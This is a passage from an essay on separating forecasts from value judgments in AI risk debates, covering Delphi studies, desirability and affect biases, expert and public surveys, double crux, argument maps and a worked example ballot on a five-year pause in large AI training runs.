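Ojanen and colleagues' study was a weak test of the Delphi method. They invited 203 people, and only 12 answered both rounds. New participants joined in the second round, and nobody received the first round's results in full, so people had little chance to change their minds in response to one another. Only two responses in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

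*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a much larger Delphi study of 272 experts, is a better model for asking what a policy would achieve. Experts estimated the probability of different levels of harm from each of 24 risks over five years, first if organizations took no further precautions specific to AI and then if they took some pragmatic ones. Without further precautions, 18 of the risks had an average estimated probability of causing a catastrophe of at least 10%. With the pragmatic precautions, only five had more than 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The difference is an estimate of the precautions' combined effect, which readers can accept or dispute without saying how much they fear a catastrophe.

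The study defined a catastrophe by examples, including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. American policymakers value a life at $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert thinking of money and one thinking of lives could therefore give very different probabilities for the same risk without disagreeing about anything. The study's organizers acknowledge that the examples at each level might not be equivalent. A ballot can avoid this problem by asking about one event per question.

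### Whether separate questions get independent answers

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analyzed six Delphi studies and found that participants gave higher probabilities to developments they wanted, and lower probabilities to ones they didn't want, than to ones they felt neutral about. The bias shrank over successive rounds but didn't always disappear. The European results are consistent with this, because participants there gave global governance a low probability but might have given it a lower one still if they hadn't wanted it.

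Some of the link between what people want and what they forecast could be reasonable, because people work for what they want and sometimes get it. But that can't explain why two people with the same information and opposite wishes would give different forecasts. The errors may partly cancel in the average if panelists' wishes differ, but not if the whole panel wants the same thing. Ecken and colleagues warn that the bias could harm decisions most when the panel's wishes align. They propose a way to estimate its size afterward, which requires a separate desirability rating from each participant. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* covers how organizers can reduce the bias beforehand through study design.

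People's feelings about a technology can also affect how risky and how beneficial they think it is. Risky activities tend to have benefits, because people ban or abandon those that are dangerous and useless. But people tend to think that riskier things are less beneficial. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) suggested that people base both judgments on an overall feeling of liking or disliking.

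In the first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power. Half had about five seconds for each rating, and the rest had no time limit. The average correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. In the second experiment, 213 American students rated three technologies, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. A text saying that nuclear power was safe lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. It also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it didn't mention benefits.

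The texts moved the rating they were aimed at in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time and in the opposite direction 23%. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 American and British participants and found the same negative link, except that reading about low benefits did not change people's view of the risks. They point out that neither study shows that feelings cause the link, since people might be inferring one judgment from the other.

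"Risky" is also a mixed term. A student who rates nuclear power as less risky may think that an accident is less likely or that one would be less terrible. Participants in the experiments weren't asked for the probability of a defined event, and feelings might have less influence on answers to that kind of question.

The two biases can pull a person in opposite directions. Someone may underestimate the probability of human extinction because they don't want it to happen. If they also dislike AI companies, they may overestimate the danger of the companies' products. So nobody can correct a forecast of AI risk simply by asking what the forecaster wants and adjusting the other way.

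Moral judgments affect beliefs about policies in much the same way. *What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) studied acts that seem wrong in themselves but might have good results, such as capital punishment. It found that people often resolve this conflict by changing their view of the facts. The more strongly people condemned an act as inherently wrong, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. Liu and Ditto concluded that "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve" in moral reasoning (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*). A later chapter, *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* (Liu, Wojcik and Ditto), argues that this makes political conflict worse, because groups with different moral values come to hold different factual beliefs too.

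Someone who thinks governments have no right to ban research may sincerely come to believe that a ban wouldn't work, while someone who thinks companies have no right to build superintelligence may come to believe that it would. Separate questions don't prevent this, but they let organizers check for it. If everyone who dislikes bans also expects them to fail, the two answers probably aren't independent. Organizers couldn't see that pattern in the answers to a single yes-or-no question.

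### Asking the public about both

Philipp Brauner and colleagues in Germany have run several surveys of this kind. For *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), they showed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts 71 statements about what AI might do in areas such as health care, art and war. Participants rated each one for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky, more beneficial and more positive overall than the public did.

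The groups also weighed risk against benefit differently. In their overall judgments, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much. Suppose both groups rated some use of AI at 5 for risk and 2 for benefit. With these weights alone, the public's overall score would be 2 − 2.5, or −0.5, and the experts' would be 2 − 1.67, or +0.33. The groups would agree about the risk and the benefit but disagree about whether the use was good overall. However, these weights may not show how people form their judgments. If Finucane and colleagues are right, people may start with the overall judgment and choose ratings of risk and benefit to match.

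Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, separated a forecast from a policy priority. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A 35-minute conversation followed, in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to Soares, and then the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members answered questions on their phones about three things:

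- the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies can develop it largely unimpeded
- their confidence in that answer
- whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the words of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement

About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who completed both surveys.

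| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability | 50% | 70% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Mean confidence, from 1 to 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |
| Agree that it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates how much participants changed their estimates. They chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of "40–60%" and "60–80%", so the median could jump 20 points when only a few people near the middle changed their answers. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

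Agreement about the priority hardly changed because it had almost no room to rise. The 3-point increase amounts to two or three people. A person who already gives extinction or disempowerment a 50% chance is above almost any threshold for acting, so a higher forecast gives them little reason to change their policy view. Strong agreement rose more, but it is unclear whether the talk made people think the outcome more likely or made the same outcome feel worse. Kestin and Soares didn't ask how bad people thought the outcome would be, and the priority question combines how likely it is with how bad it is.

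The study can't show how much of the change was due to the arguments, because no comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt they were expected to, though the survey was anonymous. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. People who attend a Wednesday evening talk about a book with that title are unusual. For comparison, AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll agreed with the statement about priorities. The event's lasting effect is unknown because the second survey came straight after it.

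The separate questions were still useful. If Kestin and Soares had asked only about priorities, the event would have seemed to have almost no effect. If they had asked only for a probability, readers might have assumed that the event changed many people's policy views.

### Cruxes and argument maps

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit, developed a technique called *double crux* for two people who want to resolve a disagreement. Duncan Sabien published a description of it in 2016. Each person looks for their own cruxes. A crux that they share but disagree about is a double crux, and they discuss that instead of the main question. Suppose one person supports a pause in AI development because it would give safety researchers time, and the other opposes it because companies would carry on in secret. Whether governments could detect secret training may be a double crux. The second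 person would support the pause if governments could detect it, and the first would stop supporting the pause if they couldn't.

A crux can also be evaluative. If two people find that their disagreement depends on whether comfortable rule by machines would be bad, they can stop exchanging forecasts. But many people have no single crux. Someone who opposes a pause both because it wouldn't work and because it would give governments too much power could lose either argument and still oppose it. Double crux also suits yes-or-no questions better than probabilities. The forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration spent weeks looking for shared cruxes, and the best one they found accounted for about one percentage point of their disagreement.

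An *argument map* is a diagram in which arrows show which claims support or attack which others. *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence*, a worked example, maps part of the debate about superintelligence. One of its main claims, which Chalmers calls the amplification premise, is that once AI is smarter than people it will lead to AI that is far smarter still. The map develops as follows:

1. Critics object that such an AI might not want to build a better one, that returns might diminish, that people might prevent it, or that resources might run out. The software finds two consistent positions: the premise is right and all the objections fail, or the reverse.
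2. Chalmers answers each objection, and the premise stands.
3. Someone attacks one of the answers by arguing that intelligence gets harder to improve as its complexity becomes apparent. The premise falls.
4. Chalmers could reply that this is only the objection about diminishing returns again. Each side now attacks the other, and the software is back to two positions.

The map shows who has answered what but doesn't weight claims, so whoever spoke last may appear to be ahead. It also doesn't label claims as empirical or evaluative. Labels wouldn't break this deadlock, because nearly all the claims in it are empirical, but they would help readers see that they need evidence about how fast AI improves. Labels would help more in a map about policy. If someone attached "the benefits are worth it" as an attack on "people will lose control", a moderator could see from the labels that an evaluative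 claim was aimed at a forecast, and move it. Someone would first have to separate the empirical and evaluative parts of terms such as "safe", which fit neither label.

A common objection to all such tools is that the people who need them don't want them. People who want to win, or who have already made up their minds, gain nothing from a diagram that exposes their weakest premise, and two people who both want to find the truth can manage with a sheet of paper. Readers may not trust the diagram either. When a long chain of plausible steps leads to a strange conclusion, many people sensibly suspect a mistake even if they can't find it, and a more detailed diagram won't reassure them.

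A shared written record has advantages for people who are willing to use it. They can leave a point and come back to it, and it is harder to deny a concession. But the objection is largely right about tools that rely on volunteers. Even among the specialists Ojanen and colleagues invited, only 6% completed both rounds. The objection is weaker when someone already has an audience and a reason to ask it questions. About half of the people at the Harvard event answered both short surveys. The organizers of the 2023 Munk Debate had their audience vote twice on one ambiguous motion, and they could have put several clearer questions on the same ballot.

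### A ballot on a pause

Below is an untested example of such a ballot. The proposal is an international agreement to ban, for five years, AI training runs that use more computing power than the largest so far.

Every voter considers the same outcome, in which, before 2100, AI systems make the decisions that govern most countries and people can't take that power back. This wording leaves open whether the outcome is bad. The date is distant because with an early one, such as 2035, a five-year pause could appear to prevent an event it only postponed.

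Voters need a common unit to compare the outcome with the losses from delay. This ballot uses one year of a worldwide recession as deep as the one in 2020. Two imaginary voters, Ruth and Karl, answer as follows.

| Question | Kind of claim | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is the outcome without the pause? | Empirical | 10% | 4% |
| How likely is it with the pause? | Empirical | 4% | 3.6% |
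| How many recession years would be as bad as the outcome? | Evaluative | 500 | 1,000 |
| How many would be as bad as the delay? | Both | 10 | 20 |
| What is the lowest probability, without a pause, at which you would support one? | Prescriptive | 3% | 20% |

The fourth answer combines a forecast of what the world would lose with a judgment of how much that loss matters. A longer ballot could ask about each separately.

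Ruth expects the pause to remove 60% of the risk and Karl expects it to remove 10%. The formula for the action threshold, C/(rL), gives 10/(0.6 × 500), or 3.3%, for Ruth and 20/(0.1 × 1,000), or 20%, for Karl. Both are close to what the voters wrote in the last row. Ruth supports the pause because her forecast is above her threshold, and Karl opposes it because his is below.

In a debate, the two voters would probably argue about how likely the outcome is, since her forecast is two and a half times his. A reader can test whether this divides them by replacing each voter's answers with the other's, one at a time, and comparing the harm the pause would then be expected to prevent with its cost, both measured in recession years.

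| Answer taken from the other voter | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 against 10, supports | 4 against 20, opposes |
| Probability without the pause | 12 against 10, supports | 10 against 20, opposes |
| Share of the risk the pause removes | 5 against 10, opposes | 24 against 20, supports |
| Badness of the outcome | 60 against 10, supports | 2 against 20, opposes |
| Cost of the delay | 30 against 20, supports | 4 against 10, opposes |

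The effect of the pause is the only point of disagreement that changes either person's verdict, and it changes both, so it is an empirical double crux. Karl already thinks losing control would be twice as bad as Ruth does, so telling him how terrible it would be wouldn't change his mind. They should discuss whether governments could detect a secret training run, and how much safety researchers could learn in five years without larger models. They don't have to agree on an exact figure, because both would support the pause if they thought it would remove more than half of the risk, and both would oppose it if they thought it would remove less than 20%.

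Someone who looks forward to machine government might write a negative number for how bad that outcome would be. They would not support a pause that made it less likely, however probable they thought it was, so their disagreement with Ruth would be about values.

The last question is partly a check on the others. Suppose Karl had written 50% instead of 20%. His other answers don't explain such a high threshold, so he probably has an objection that the ballot didn't cover, perhaps that no government should have the power to inspect every data center. A threshold of 50% would mean he considers the pause as bad as 50 recession years, not 20. Persuading him that it would remove 60% of the risk would then no longer be enough, because it would prevent only 24 recession years of harm. He would also have to accept Ruth's forecast of 10%, which would raise the harm prevented to 60. If he answered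 that no probability would be high enough, he would be objecting on principle, and the arithmetic would not apply.

Karl's doubt that the pause would work could also come from his dislike of bans, as Liu and Ditto's findings suggest. The organizers could test this by asking some voters a different version of the second question, in which a chip shortage stops the same training runs for five years without government involvement. If people who dislike bans expected the shortage to reduce the risk much more than the agreement would, they might have a good reason, such as the chance of secret training under a ban, and the organizers could ask them for it. If they had none, their opinion of bans had probably affected their forecast.
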